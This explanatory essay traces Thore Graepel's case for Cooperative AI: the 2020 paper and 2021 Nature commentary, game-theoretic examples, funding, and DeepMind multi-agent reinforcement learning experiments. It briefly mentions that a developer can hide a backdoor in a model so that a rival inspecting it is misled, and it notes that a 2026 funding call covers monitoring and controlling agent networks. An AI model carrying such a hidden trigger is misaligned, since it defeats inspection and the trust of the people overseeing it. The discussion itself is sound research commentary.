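# Thore Graepel's argument that AI needs the ability to cooperate

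## What does Graepel argue, and where?

Thore Graepel is a machine-learning researcher at Google DeepMind and University College London who helped to build AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional Go player on a full-sized board. He has argued, mostly in work written with colleagues, that AI systems need the ability to cooperate with people and with one another, that this ability is a distinct part of intelligence, and that AI research has neglected it. The field that formed around this argument is called Cooperative AI, and its research is meant to help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare.

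The fullest version comes from Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a paper with eight authors, of whom Graepel is the last. Its core comes down to five steps:

1. AI systems will increasingly act among people and other AI systems, for instance as self-driving cars or as personal assistants that answer their owner's email.
2. Most situations of this sort allow joint gains: some outcome is better for everyone involved than the one they would otherwise reach.
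3. Realising those gains takes skills (understanding others, communicating, making commitments, building institutions) that an agent does not pick up by becoming good at solitary tasks or at winning.
4. AI research has concentrated on solitary tasks and on winning.
5. Cooperation should therefore be a research goal in its own right, next to established ones such as safety, fairness and robustness.

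A traffic example from the same paper illustrates the third step. A driver in heavy traffic wants to cross several lanes. The driver behind would gladly leave a gap, but only if the first driver will keep moving across instead of staying in the lane. Both drivers benefit if the second can rely on the first. If the first driver can't make a believable promise, the second won't leave a gap, and better steering or sharper cameras won't change that.

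As it stands, the argument has a gap between its fourth and fifth steps. If any system good enough at everything else also turned out to be good at cooperation, nobody would need a separate research programme for it. Graepel and five co-authors filled this gap in a 2021 commentary in the journal *Nature*. According to the University of Waterloo's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021), they doubted that work on other kinds of AI would produce cooperative intelligence as a side effect.

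Dafoe and colleagues also give a reason for haste that would hold even if the forecast were wrong. Cooperation relies on shared vocabularies, precedents and conventions, which are hard to change once many parties have adopted them. AI systems deployed early could lock in a poor arrangement before anyone works out a better one.

The first step was a prediction in 2020 and is now a routine planning assumption. In June 2026, Google DeepMind and several other funders offered up to $10 million for safety research on what they called "a Multi-Agent World" (*Investing in multi-agent AI safety research*, 2026). Google DeepMind also wrote in the announcement that for the past decade it had focused on making individual models more capable, helpful and safe, which bears on the fourth step.

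### Three kinds of game

The second and third steps use a distinction from game theory. A game is any situation in which each player's result depends on the other players' choices as well as its own, and a payoff is a number that measures how good a result is for a player. Dafoe and colleagues sort games by how far the players' payoffs rise and fall together.

Go is at one end because it is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain always equals the other's loss. No outcome is better than another for both players, so they have nothing to cooperate about.

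Common-interest games are at the opposite end. In these games, whatever is better for one player is better for all. For example, two drivers who meet on an unmarked road must each pick a side. They pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, and crash otherwise. Neither has a reason to deceive the other, but they can still crash if they cannot tell which side the other will pick.

Between the two lie mixed-motive games, in which interests partly agree and partly conflict. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two players chooses, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or to defect (to look after oneself at the other's expense). The first number in each cell is the first player's payoff and the second number is the second player's:

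| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second player cooperates, the first gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the second player defects, the first gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. The first player does better by defecting in either case, and because the table is symmetrical, so does the second. Both therefore defect and get 2 in total, when they would have got 6 by both cooperating. This is a social dilemma, a mixed-motive game in which each player is tempted to act in a way that leaves everyone worse off if they all do it.

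Now suppose the first player can make a binding promise to cooperate if, and only if, the second player does. The second player then gets 3 for cooperating or 1 for defecting, so cooperation becomes the selfish choice. The first player also does better with the promise than without it. The players cooperate without becoming any kinder, because one can make a commitment and the other can believe it, which is the sort of skill the third step is about.

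The same table shows why skill at winning is a poor substitute for the ability to cooperate. If the game is scored by margin, like a match, mutual cooperation (3–3) and mutual defection (1–1) are both draws. A player who cares only about coming out ahead has no reason to prefer mutual cooperation, and can never get ahead by cooperating. Dafoe and colleagues make the general point that two-player zero-sum games give agents "no opportunity" to learn how to cooperate.

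Most of the simplest games, in which two players have two moves each, mix conflict with common interest. Graepel and his co-authors cite a classification of these games popularised by Robinson and Goforth, and the count behind it is easy to reproduce. Each player can rank the four possible outcomes from best to worst in 24 ways, which makes 24 × 24 = 576 pairs of rankings. Swapping the labels on either player's moves doesn't change the game, so the number of different games is a quarter of that, 144. In a game of pure conflict, the second player's ranking has to be the exact reverse of the first's, which leaves 24 pairs, or 6 games. Another 6 are games of pure common interest, and the other 132 are mixed.

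The count is decent support for the claim that joint gains are usually possible, but it does not show how often agents need any special skill to get them. People and machines do not meet the 144 games equally often, and Dafoe and colleagues believe pure conflict is rare in real life, but they did not measure how rare. A game can also contain plenty of common interest and pose no problem, because each player's best move already leads to the outcome both like most. In exactly one of the 144, the prisoner's dilemma, both players have a move that is best whatever the other does, yet they end up worse off than they could have been. Some of the others cause different problems. For example, a game may have two stable outcomes, and the players disagree about which to settle on.

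The paper gives two more reasons to think pure conflict is rare, and these apply better to real life. Once there is a third player, two of the three can usually gain by joining forces, if only against the third. And even rivals may be able to trade when one can do the other a favour by giving something up.

### Graepel's path to the argument

Graepel studied physics in Hamburg, London and Berlin and took a doctorate in machine learning at the Technical University of Berlin in 2001. After research posts in Zurich and London, he joined Microsoft Research in Cambridge in 2003. He later joined the board of the Partnership on AI, a body that promotes responsible AI, and his biography on its website lists the products that came out of his Microsoft years. The best known is TrueSkill, which ranks and matches players on Microsoft's Xbox Live gaming service. According to Graepel in *Sitemap*, TrueSkill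 can work out an individual's skill from team results. His early work therefore already dealt with groups of players, though the task was to rate them by who beat whom.

Graepel has been at DeepMind since 2015 and led its multi-agent research team, according to CogX's *Thore Graepel*, a conference biography written before his later spell elsewhere. He co-wrote the AlphaGo paper with nineteen others. It was published in *Nature* in 2016 and reported a 5–0 victory over the European champion. He also co-wrote the papers on its successors, AlphaGo Zero (2017) and AlphaZero (2018), which learned by playing against themselves, without human games. In 2020, Graepel, Dafoe and their colleagues complained that the most renowned achievements of multi-agent research come from games of pure conflict. Their list includes Go, for which they cite the AlphaGo paper, so Graepel was criticising a research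 habit he had helped make famous.

The first draft of the 2020 paper dates from August 2019, and the version in circulation is dated 15 December 2020. Three days earlier, NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, had hosted its first workshop on the subject. *Cooperative AI* (Graepel, Amodei and colleagues, 2020) sets out the workshop's aims in much the same words as the paper. Graepel is listed first among the nine organisers, and he and Allan Dafoe gave the opening talk together. The *Nature* commentary, *Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground*, by Dafoe, Yoram Bachrach, Gillian Hadfield, Eric Horvitz, Kate Larson and Graepel, was published on 4 May 2021.

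These are presumably the two texts that Norman and Hammond (2025), in *Thore Graepel Joins Board of Trustees*, credit with launching the field. That is a little generous, since Dafoe and colleagues point out that the computer scientist Sarit Kraus had argued in 1997 for studying cooperation between agents with mixed motives. Kraus was also one of the workshop's organisers. The two texts gave the field a name, a common vocabulary and, before long, funding.

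The money went to a new charity, the Cooperative AI Foundation, which the *Nature* commentary announced with $15 million from a Swiss nonprofit, the Center on Emerging Risk Research. GovAI's *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a page from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which Dafoe founded, traces the charity's creation to the 2020 paper. Graepel was not among the five prospective trustees in 2021, who included three of his co-authors on the commentary, but he joined the board in October 2025. Four of the six people who wrote the commentary are now trustees, and a fifth, Larson, is an adviser. This overlap is natural in a young field, but it means that the Foundation's existence isn't independent evidence for the claim of neglect. Fernández Ashman (2026), in *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, announced that a chief executive would start in October 2026, with Hadfield as chair.

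Graepel spent part of the intervening time away from the subject, after leaving DeepMind to lead computational science, AI and machine learning at Altos Labs, a company that tries to reverse disease by rejuvenating cells. By 30 October 2025, when Norman and Hammond announced his place on the board, he had recently returned to Google DeepMind to lead a team on "post-AGI futures", meaning what may follow once AI reaches about human level across most tasks. The Cooperative AI Foundation's website lists him among its trustees as Distinguished Research Scientist at Google DeepMind and Chair of Machine Learning at University College London.

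### How much of it is Graepel's own?

Graepel wrote both founding texts with co-authors, as he did all seven papers he lists on his website. He makes the argument on his own only in lectures and short statements, where it is recognisable but less detailed.

The best evidence is a Turing Lecture that Graepel gave alone at the British Library on 24 February 2017. Its abstract survives in an events listing, ianVisits' *The Role of Multi-agent Learning in Artificial Intelligence Research at DeepMind* (2017). Graepel probably wrote the abstract, though it switches to the third person halfway through. It begins with Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, followed by the claim that, in evolutionary terms, the richest environments for an agent "are themselves evolving collections of agents", such as other organisms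 or companies in a market. An agent surrounded by others that keep adapting faces a problem that keeps changing, so by this definition it needs more intelligence than an agent alone with a fixed puzzle.

That is an argument for studying many agents at once, but not for cooperation in particular, since rivals make an environment rich just as partners do. Graepel gave equal weight to two examples in the lecture. One was how cooperation arises among self-interested agents, which he and his colleagues were studying in simulated social dilemmas. The other was AlphaGo, which he presented as a success of multi-agent learning because the program had improved by playing against itself. The definition he used also measures what a single agent can achieve. In the 2020 paper, by contrast, social intelligence is the ability of groups to cooperate effectively in solving their problems, and the paper favors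 moving away from zero-sum games like Go. Between February 2017 and the end of 2020, the emphasis shifted from using other agents for training to making cooperation the goal.

His other solo statements are less relevant to this argument. His 2019 TEDx talk, *The human pursuit of artificial intelligence*, was about AI in general. When he joined the Partnership on AI's board, he called for "sustained, collaborative and informed discussion" of the technology, but this concerned cooperation among people rather than whether machines should learn to cooperate. The mathematician Hannah Fry also interviewed him and three other DeepMind researchers about cooperative AI for the podcast episode *Better together* (2022).

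Graepel can fairly be credited with the first step and much of the interest behind the second. He put forward the third, fourth and fifth with co-authors, and the credit can't be cleanly divided. Dafoe had been a social scientist working on great-power conflict, according to 80,000 Hours' introduction to an interview with him, so the paper's passages on arms control and pandemics are probably more his, and the complaint about the games favoured in reinforcement learning is probably more that of the DeepMind authors. But this is a guess from their careers. Graepel showed his support for the whole argument by helping to organise the workshop, presenting the paper there and later joining the Foundation's board. Norman and Hammond, writing for that Foundation, report that he regards cooperative social skills among artificial agents as "fundamental". Although the word is theirs, their report is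 about the closest the written record comes to a recent personal statement of the thesis.

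## Is cooperation a distinct ability, and has AI research neglected it?

Graepel's argument holds only if a system can be bad at cooperation while being good at nearly everything else. To make that case, Dafoe and colleagues divide the ability to cooperate into four capabilities: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. They illustrate these with small games and with self-driving cars. The games are well chosen because in each one cooperation fails for lack of a different capability.

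### The four capabilities in traffic

An agent has understanding, in their sense, if it adequately takes into account the consequences of its actions, what others will do, or the beliefs and preferences behind others' behaviour. It need not reason about these explicitly, and habits that evolution or training has fitted to other agents also count. A self-driving car, for example, has to judge whether a pedestrian who is walking fast and looking at a phone has noticed it. Sometimes two parties fail to cooperate only because they lack understanding. Suppose two researchers, Ann and Ben, want to work together. Ann prefers one problem whatever Ben does, while Ben is happy with either as long as Ann takes the same one. Ben only needs to know which problem Ann prefers, because they will end up working apart if he guesses wrong.

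Communication is the explicit exchange of information, and it needs enough shared background for the messages to be understood. The car must recognise that a police officer's wave means "go through", and it should be able to warn the cars behind it about debris on the road. Knowing what the other side wants may not be enough, as the game Stag Hunt shows. Two hunters each get 1 if both hunt stag. A hunter who goes for hare gets 0 whatever the other does, and one who goes for stag alone gets −1.2. Both know all this and both would like the stag, but a hunter should try for it only if more than about 55% sure that the other will too (1.2 ÷ 2.2). If both are less sure than that, they settle for hare. It helps if one of them says "stag", because a hunter who expects the other to believe this does better by actually hunting stag.

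Talk is less useful when interests conflict, and then agents may need commitment, the ability to make promises or threats that others have reason to believe. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver can pretend not to have heard the other say "I'm going straight", but it is harder to ignore a driver who visibly can't turn the wheel. In another, more everyday example from the paper, a driver waiting for a parking space blocks the cars behind. The driver would let them pass if their drivers could promise not to take the space, but they can't, so everyone waits.

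Dafoe and colleagues use "institutions" to mean sets of rules that shape behaviour, from conventions such as driving on the left, through norms that people enforce by disapproval, to laws and governments. An institution for road traffic might be a congestion charge, or a navigation app that spreads cars over several routes so that everyone gets home sooner. The app would work only if each driver did better by following it than by ignoring it. Dafoe and colleagues cite a conjecture by the political scientist James Fearon that designing institutions, or "changing the game", is the harder and more important kind of cooperation problem.

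A Go program needs a lot of understanding, since it has to anticipate replies many moves ahead, but it doesn't need communication, commitment or institutions. One player's gain is the other's loss, so neither has a reason to listen to a message the other wants to send, and no promise could leave both better off. The rules of Go are a kind of institution, but people supply them, and the players could never agree to change them.

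The case for distinctness is therefore weakest for understanding. Research on winning improves understanding, and the benefits can extend to games that are not purely competitive. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of counterfactual regret minimisation, a technique from poker programs that other researchers later used to improve performance in mixed-motive games.

However, more understanding can also make cooperation worse. If two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma exactly three times and both know which round is the last, defecting in that round can't affect any later one, so both defect. If each also knows that the other has worked this out, nothing they do in round two can affect round three, so they defect in round two as well. If each knows that the other has worked out this second step too, they also defect in round one. Players who know less about each other's reasoning can't complete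 this argument, so they may still cooperate. The better reasoners do worse here, which is probably the paper's clearest theoretical support for treating cooperation as a distinct ability. But the argument depends on a known last round, which few real dealings have.

### Whose ability is it?

Dafoe and colleagues define social intelligence as an ability of groups, yet they describe most of the four capabilities as skills of individual agents. They do distinguish an individual perspective, on how one agent can achieve its goals among others, from a planner perspective, on how a whole population can do well. The choice between these perspectives matters a great deal for measuring progress.

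If the ability to cooperate belongs to groups, the natural test is to put a group in a situation and compare its joint result with the best it could have reached. Two players who get a total of 2 from a prisoner's dilemma, when they could have got 6, have done badly. The test is simple, but it doesn't show what caused the result. Cars may cross a junction smoothly because their drivers are good at reading each other or because the junction has traffic lights.

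If the ability to cooperate belongs to individuals, researchers have to test one agent at a time with various partners, and its score depends on the partners. With the payoffs in the earlier table, an agent that always cooperates gets 3 when paired with another like itself and 0 when paired with one that always defects. The defector gets 5 from that pairing, so a test that counts only an agent's own payoff rewards exploiting others. A fair test would need to use unfamiliar partners and count their payoffs too.

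The same system can do well on a test of how a group cooperates and badly on a test of how each agent cooperates with people. Dafoe and colleagues report that self-driving cars which performed well among other autonomous vehicles struggled with assertive human drivers, even when those drivers did no more than inch forward at a junction. Some recent work mainly evaluates the rules that agents act under, rather than the agents or groups themselves. On the Cooperative AI Foundation's website, Emanuel Tewolde presents CoopEval, a framework for comparing mechanisms that are meant to produce cooperation.

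### Would a capable system learn to cooperate anyway?

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, objected in an interview with Dafoe that if cooperation is useful, a capable system should learn it without a special research programme. He argued that an agent that can't cooperate where people use it is bad at its job, so companies have a commercial reason to fix it. He also argued that a system near or above human level should be able to work out how to avoid conflict, much as thoughtful people do.

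Dafoe conceded that almost any way of developing AI will produce some cooperative skill, because it is useful for so many purposes. But he claimed that extra work now would make powerful systems more cooperative when they arrive, and he compared this to the case for starting safety research early. This claim is weaker than the doubt he and Graepel had expressed in *Nature* that cooperation would arise as a side effect. The question is then one of timing, because a sceptic can accept that cooperation takes skill and still expect AI to develop it soon enough.

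Wiblin also remarked that today's language models already seem cooperative. Dafoe replied that they are nice, which is different from being cooperative. Someone who sends an AI system to negotiate wants it to represent their interests faithfully, so an agent that gives everything away would be useless to them. The skill is finding a deal that benefits both sides when each agent is loyal to its own side. Dafoe considers it an open question how much of this skill current models have.

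Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who reviewed the *Nature* commentary in his Alignment Newsletter, took a position between these two. He agreed that its goals were worth pursuing, but he wasn't sure that training agents together by trial and error was the best way to make AI systems cooperate. He suggested that it might be better to train a large language model first and then use human judgments to fine-tune it to be cooperative. Researchers would still pursue cooperation deliberately, but they would do so by adjusting a generally capable system.

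The extreme form of the objection, which Dafoe calls the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis", is that AGI, or human-level AI, will be so good at cooperating that it can solve even global coordination problems. There are serious reasons to believe something like this. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, an essay published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) point out that AGIs, unlike people, could let their counterparts inspect copies of them until the counterparts were satisfied about what they had committed to. Two AGIs could also build a successor whose goal was to carry out their treaty, which people can't do either.

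Inspection helps only if it can find what matters, however, and Dafoe doubts that it always will. A developer can hide a backdoor, a trigger that completely changes a model's behaviour, so a rival could examine the whole network and still misread it. Dafoe adds that AI systems may have goals much stranger than people's, and lack the shared biology and culture that help people read one another. Clifton and colleagues also think conflict could persist, partly because of strategic pressures early in AGI development. They add that commitments can be incompatible. In Chicken, two drivers who both lock their steering wheels will crash, however good they are at making commitments.

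A more basic answer to Wiblin is that much of what makes cooperation possible lies outside the agent. Dafoe and colleagues note that an agent can make some commitments alone, for example by destroying its own options, but that the other four ways they list (reputation, a trusted authority, contracts and secure hardware) all depend on some social infrastructure. A brilliant driver who has just arrived in a town has no reputation there and can't enforce a contract without a court.

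History also affects what an agent can learn. A system that learns by trial, error and reward has to try cooperating to discover that it is worthwhile, and the attempt may go badly when nobody else joins in. In a town of hare hunters, the first to hunt stag gets −1.2 instead of 0 and learns to go back to hares. Dafoe and colleagues similarly argue that moving to a new cooperative arrangement is often harder than maintaining an existing one, because agents have no experience of the new one working. They think the move may require a deeper, more theoretical understanding. This partly supports Wiblin, since a generally capable system might well have that understanding.

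This answer rebuts the claim that intelligence alone will be enough, but it doesn't really show that cooperation is a distinct ability. If agents are held back by a lack of courts, records and conventions, somebody has to build those things, and better agents are only part of the remedy. Cooperation deserves its own research whether or not it is a distinct ability. The case for that research is stronger for commitment and institutions than for understanding, and it rests more on the relations between agents than on anything within a single agent.

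Gillian Hadfield, one of Graepel's co-authors on the commentary, goes further and rejects the idea that cooperation is an extra ability. In a talk in *New Directions in Cooperative AI*, Hadfield (2022) argued that cooperation is the core of human intelligence, rather than something people later build on individual skill. In Hadfield's view, the capacity to read a group's rules and help maintain them is at that core. This is hard to reconcile with the commentary itself, which called the solitary agent a sensible starting point for AI and compared it to an infant that must first learn how its surroundings work. If Hadfield's later view is right, the field was wrong to start with solitary agents, as well as to stop there.

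### Solitary machines and board games

The commentary's main charge was that AI research had "long been steeped in a kind of methodological individualism". In the social sciences, methodological individualism usually means explaining what groups do through the choices of their members. Graepel and colleagues use the term for treating a machine in a world with no other agents as the standard AI problem, and they cite introductory textbooks as evidence. They also share the 2020 paper's complaint that most of the headline results in multi-agent research came from two-player zero-sum games.

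They can see why researchers liked these games. People care about them, it is easy to check whether a program beats its opponent, and a program that trains against others of its own level always has a suitable challenge. The mathematics is also unusually convenient. In the following game, each player secretly shows heads or tails, and the numbers are what the second player pays the first:

| | Second player shows heads | Second player shows tails |
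|---|---|---|
| First player shows heads | 2 | −1 |
| First player shows tails | −1 | 1 |

If the first player shows heads with probability *p*, the average payment is 3*p* − 1 when the second player shows heads and 1 − 2*p* when the second player shows tails. Both equal 0.2 at *p* = 0.4. So by showing heads 40% of the time, the first player gets 0.2 per round on average, whatever the second player does. Any other probability gives a worse result against one of the two replies. This is the minimax strategy, the one with the best worst case. The second player's minimax strategy is also to show heads 40% of the time, which limits the average loss to 0.2.

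Dafoe and colleagues explain why such games are tractable. If both sides play minimax, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, which is called a Nash equilibrium. A computer can find these strategies efficiently with linear programming, which here means choosing the probabilities that make the guaranteed result as high as possible. The guarantee holds against every opponent. Go is much too large to solve this way, but the theory still defines perfect play.

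Very little of this carries over to cooperation. In the Stag Hunt, the minimax strategy is to hunt hare, which guarantees 0 but leaves both hunters without a stag. In a two-player zero-sum game such as Go, any optimal strategy for one player forms a solution with any optimal strategy for the other, so Go programs don't need a convention for choosing among them. The two drivers on an unmarked road do need one, because they have to pick the same side.

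Dafoe and colleagues' first argument that the field's attention was misplaced is that only 6 of the 144 simple games are purely conflicting. Pure conflict gets rarer as games get larger. If two players ranked the outcomes at random, the chance that one ranking would be the exact reverse of the other would fall from one in 24 with four outcomes to one in 362,880 with nine, the number of outcomes when each player has three moves. But real payoffs aren't random. People designed Go as a contest, and they set up elections and sports leagues in much the same way.

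For evidence about the research itself, they analysed citations. They used keywords such as "chess", "social dilemma" and "coalitional" to sort papers on multi-agent problems into those about common interest, mixed motives or conflict, then looked at which of these papers different fields cited. In machine learning and reinforcement learning, around 10–15% of citations to multi-agent work went to papers on conflict, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research.

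Dafoe and colleagues rightly call the keywords a "rough proxy". A paper that mentions chess may be about search methods, and a passing citation of AlphaGo as proof that reinforcement learning works counts as much as a citation in a study that builds on it. Such errors are probably more common in machine learning than in economics, which would exaggerate the gap. Still, a difference of at least two and a half times is probably partly real. But 85–90% of machine learning's multi-agent citations went to papers that the keywords did not mark as conflict. The analysis also leaves out single-agent research, so it can't test the charge of individualism. The main evidence for that charge is the textbooks.

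The 4% figure suggests that only part of AI research neglected cooperation. As Dafoe and colleagues describe, researchers on multi-agent systems had been working on auctions, negotiation and disaster response since the 1990s. Conflict got so much of the attention mainly in deep learning and reinforcement learning, where the famous results came from. But by 2020, researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning were turning to games of common interest such as Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and Overcooked, a video game about running a kitchen. Work on mixed-motive problems such as alliance politics and tax policy was growing too.

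### The charge in 2026

About half of the charge still holds. The complaint about solitary machines is out of date, because developers increasingly put AI agents to work in groups. But most of these groups are teams under a single person or organisation, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, which sets out the terms of the June 2026 funding call. Agents in such a team share a common interest if they work as intended. They need to understand one another and communicate, but their owner sets the rules and they have little reason to doubt each other's promises. Agents that answer to different owners will need commitment and institutions most, and they are only beginning to share the same digital infrastructure. Most safety evaluations also still "analyze models in isolation", according to Google DeepMind's announcement of the call.

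The $10 million call offers up to $300,000 for exploratory projects and $300,000 to $1 million for more ambitious ones. It covers realistic test environments, studies of how networks of agents behave and fail, and ways to monitor and control them. It also covers stress tests of the protocols that agents use for identity, reputation and commitment, which is the part closest to the 2020 paper. Overall, though, the emphasis has moved from helping agents find joint gains to preventing harm when they interact.

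The selection criteria reflect Wiblin's objection. Under "philanthropic fit", reviewers consider whether a failure of markets, coordination or incentives makes companies unlikely to solve the problem themselves. In *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026), Lewis Hammond, the Cooperative AI Foundation's research director, accepts that market forces will deal with some of the problems and expects others to "fall through the gaps". That is more plausible than a blanket claim of neglect, because a company has good reason to make its own agents work well together but less reason to pay for a reputation system that its competitors could use for free.

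Two of the funders, the Foundation and Google DeepMind, are too close to the argument to be neutral judges of it. But the subject now has support beyond its founders, including from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, and ARIA, a British government research agency. The field is still small. The whole call is worth $10 million, compared with the $15 million the Foundation started with in 2021, and the Foundation's next group of PhD fellows has 14 members, according to its website.

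## What have experiments on cooperation shown?

Graepel and his DeepMind colleagues ran experiments on cooperation well before they wrote the 2020 paper. They mostly used multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn by trial, error and reward in a shared environment. The agents were tiny by present standards, so the results provide little direct evidence about today's models. The experiments are still useful because the researchers could change one thing at a time, including how capable the agents were.

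### Gathering and Wolfpack

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is a single move. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) pointed out that cooperating in real life is usually a course of action that somebody has to learn, which may be harder or easier than learning to defect. They built two small video games to study the difference.

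In Gathering, two players collect apples on a grid. Each apple gives a reward of 1 and regrows after a delay. Players can also fire a beam, and two hits take the other player out of the game for a while. Hits earn no reward, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself. Leibo and colleagues counted frequent firing as defection.

In Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a set distance gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. The larger reward reflects the idea that two wolves can guard a carcass from scavengers better than one. A wolf defects by hunting alone.

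The agents responded to incentives much as one would expect. In Gathering, they fired more when apples grew back slowly or when a hit kept the rival away for longer. In Wolfpack, a bigger team bonus or a larger capture distance led to more joint captures. The wolves found two ways to cooperate. They either met first and then hunted together, or one found the prey and waited for the other.

Leibo and colleagues then matched peaceful agents against aggressive ones in Gathering, and lone hunters against pack hunters in Wolfpack, and entered the average scores in two-by-two tables. Both games produced prisoner's dilemmas, so they can look like the same game when reduced to a table. But agents with larger neural networks defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack.

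This happened because a larger network helped agents learn whichever behaviour was harder. An agent can pick apples peacefully while almost ignoring the other player, but it needs practice to hit a moving rival. In Wolfpack, hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone.

This finding counts against the expectation that cooperation rises steadily with general ability. It is also slightly awkward for Graepel's thesis, because the peaceful agents in Gathering didn't have much cooperative skill and just left each other alone. The default networks had two hidden layers of 32 units each, so the finding is more useful as a counterexample than as a prediction about large models.

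In both of these games, agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more. This is surprising because, in the theory of repeated games, patient players often find it easier to cooperate, since they care about later retaliation. In Gathering, the likely reason is that firing takes time now but brings in extra apples later. The agents also treated each other as part of the environment and did not reason about how the other was learning, so the usual argument about retaliation barely applied.

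### Sharing apples

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) put twelve agents on one map with apples that grow back faster when more apples remain nearby. An empty spot has a 10% chance per step of growing an apple if more than four apples lie within two squares of it, a 1% chance if only one or two do, and no chance if none do. An agent with a map to itself learned to harvest sustainably.

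For about 900 episodes, twelve agents together wandered at random and apples stayed plentiful. Then they got good at harvesting and stripped the map of apples, until they were collecting less than half as many as when they had moved at random. The harvest recovered from about episode 1,500 and ended slightly above its original level.

The recovery came about because the agents had learned to use a beam to knock each other out of the game for 25 steps at a time, so fewer of them were picking at once. This looks like cooperation if one only counts apples. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents often used up the apples before the episode ended. When only one agent had a beam, it took over a patch, kept the others out and harvested it sustainably, while the other eleven depleted most of the rest. Walls made it easier to guard a patch, and the harvest became more unequal.

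Perolat and colleagues measured equality and peace (how much of the time agents stayed in play) as well as the total harvest. They also estimated that, late in training, the group would have collected the most if seven of the twelve agents never fired, although each agent did better by firing. So the agents had escaped the worst outcome but were still in a social dilemma.

In a follow-up, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, changed the agents' rewards. They borrowed a formula from behavioural economics:

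adjusted reward = *r* − α*E* − β*G*

Here *r* is what the agent earned, *E* is the average amount by which the others are ahead of it (counting 0 for anyone who isn't), and *G* is the average amount by which it is ahead of them. The first penalty is a crude model of envy and the second of guilt. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. Suppose one of five agents has 10 apples and the rest have none. The rich agent's guilt penalty is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, and each of the others has an envy penalty of 5 × 2.5 = 12.5. In the games themselves, they applied the formula to running totals in which older rewards count for less, because agents collect apples at different moments.

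They tested groups of five in two games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the field to clean a polluted water supply, which earns nothing. In Harvest, agents share apples that grow back as in the earlier experiment, and they can fine one another. A fine costs the agent who imposes it 1 and the target 50. (Agents could impose fines in Cleanup as well.)

Ordinary agents did badly in both games. Groups of five guilty agents solved Cleanup, with two agents doing most of the cleaning. Envy didn't help there, because fining an idle agent doesn't make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, but a single envious agent could keep the apples from running out by fining those who took too many. The group lost a great deal to these fines.

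Both penalties worked by turning a long-term harm into an earlier loss of reward, and when Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, the benefit disappeared. Agents with the guilt penalty were also easy to exploit, so that penalty worked only when most of the group had it. Their behavior is close to what Dafoe later called being nice, as opposed to being cooperative.

Incentives can also come from outside the group of agents. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022), a thesis that Graepel co-supervised, describes a planner that watches agents play and gives them extra rewards and penalties. In simple two-player games, agents that started with a 25% chance of cooperating learned to cooperate when the planner was present and to defect when it was absent. Baumann switched the planner off after 4,000 episodes. Cooperation continued in some games, but in others it needed continuing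 rewards and penalties, although these became smaller over time.

### Teammates and strangers

Graepel's best-known cooperation experiment included human players. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents to play Capture the Flag in a version of the video game Quake III Arena. Each of two teams tries to carry the other's flag back to its own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. The agents saw only the screen and the game points, and they trained with changing teammates on changing maps.

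Forty experienced players then joined a tournament in which the organisers mixed people and agents at random. Players didn't know who was an agent, and they weren't allowed to talk. On average, a pair of humans captured 16 fewer flags per game than a pair of agents. The only people who beat two agents had an agent as a teammate, and even then their chance of winning was about 5%. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) reported in *Capture the Flag*, their announcement of the study's publication in *Science*, that participants had rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players.

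That rating is good evidence that the agents could work well with strangers, and because players didn't know who was human and who was an agent, it rules out a bias for or against AI. But players may have liked the agents partly because they helped win games. The agents hit 80% of their targets, compared with 48% for humans, and took about 258 milliseconds to fire at a new opponent, compared with 559 for humans. Fast reactions don't fully explain the agents' success, because agents with a built-in delay of 267 milliseconds still lost only 21% of games to strong players.

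The skill ratings don't show how much of the rest was teamwork. Jaderberg and colleagues assumed that a team's strength is the sum of its members' ratings, so a brilliant player who ignores teammates could get the same rating as a decent player who helps them.

In a separate trial, two professional game testers played against a pair of agents on one fixed map. The testers worked out the agents' favourite routes and talked constantly as they avoided those routes. After six hours they could win consistently, though they won only 25% of games on changing maps. The agents could not talk to each other outside the game and did not adapt to the testers, so they could not counter a plan that two people had made together. Teammates in Capture the Flag also have little need for commitment, because they win or lose together.

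*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021, with Graepel as last author) introduced a more systematic test, with over 80 scenarios including social dilemmas, resource sharing and team contests. Agents can practise freely in each game's environment. The test uses the same environment, but some or all of the other players are usually unfamiliar agents that the researchers trained separately.

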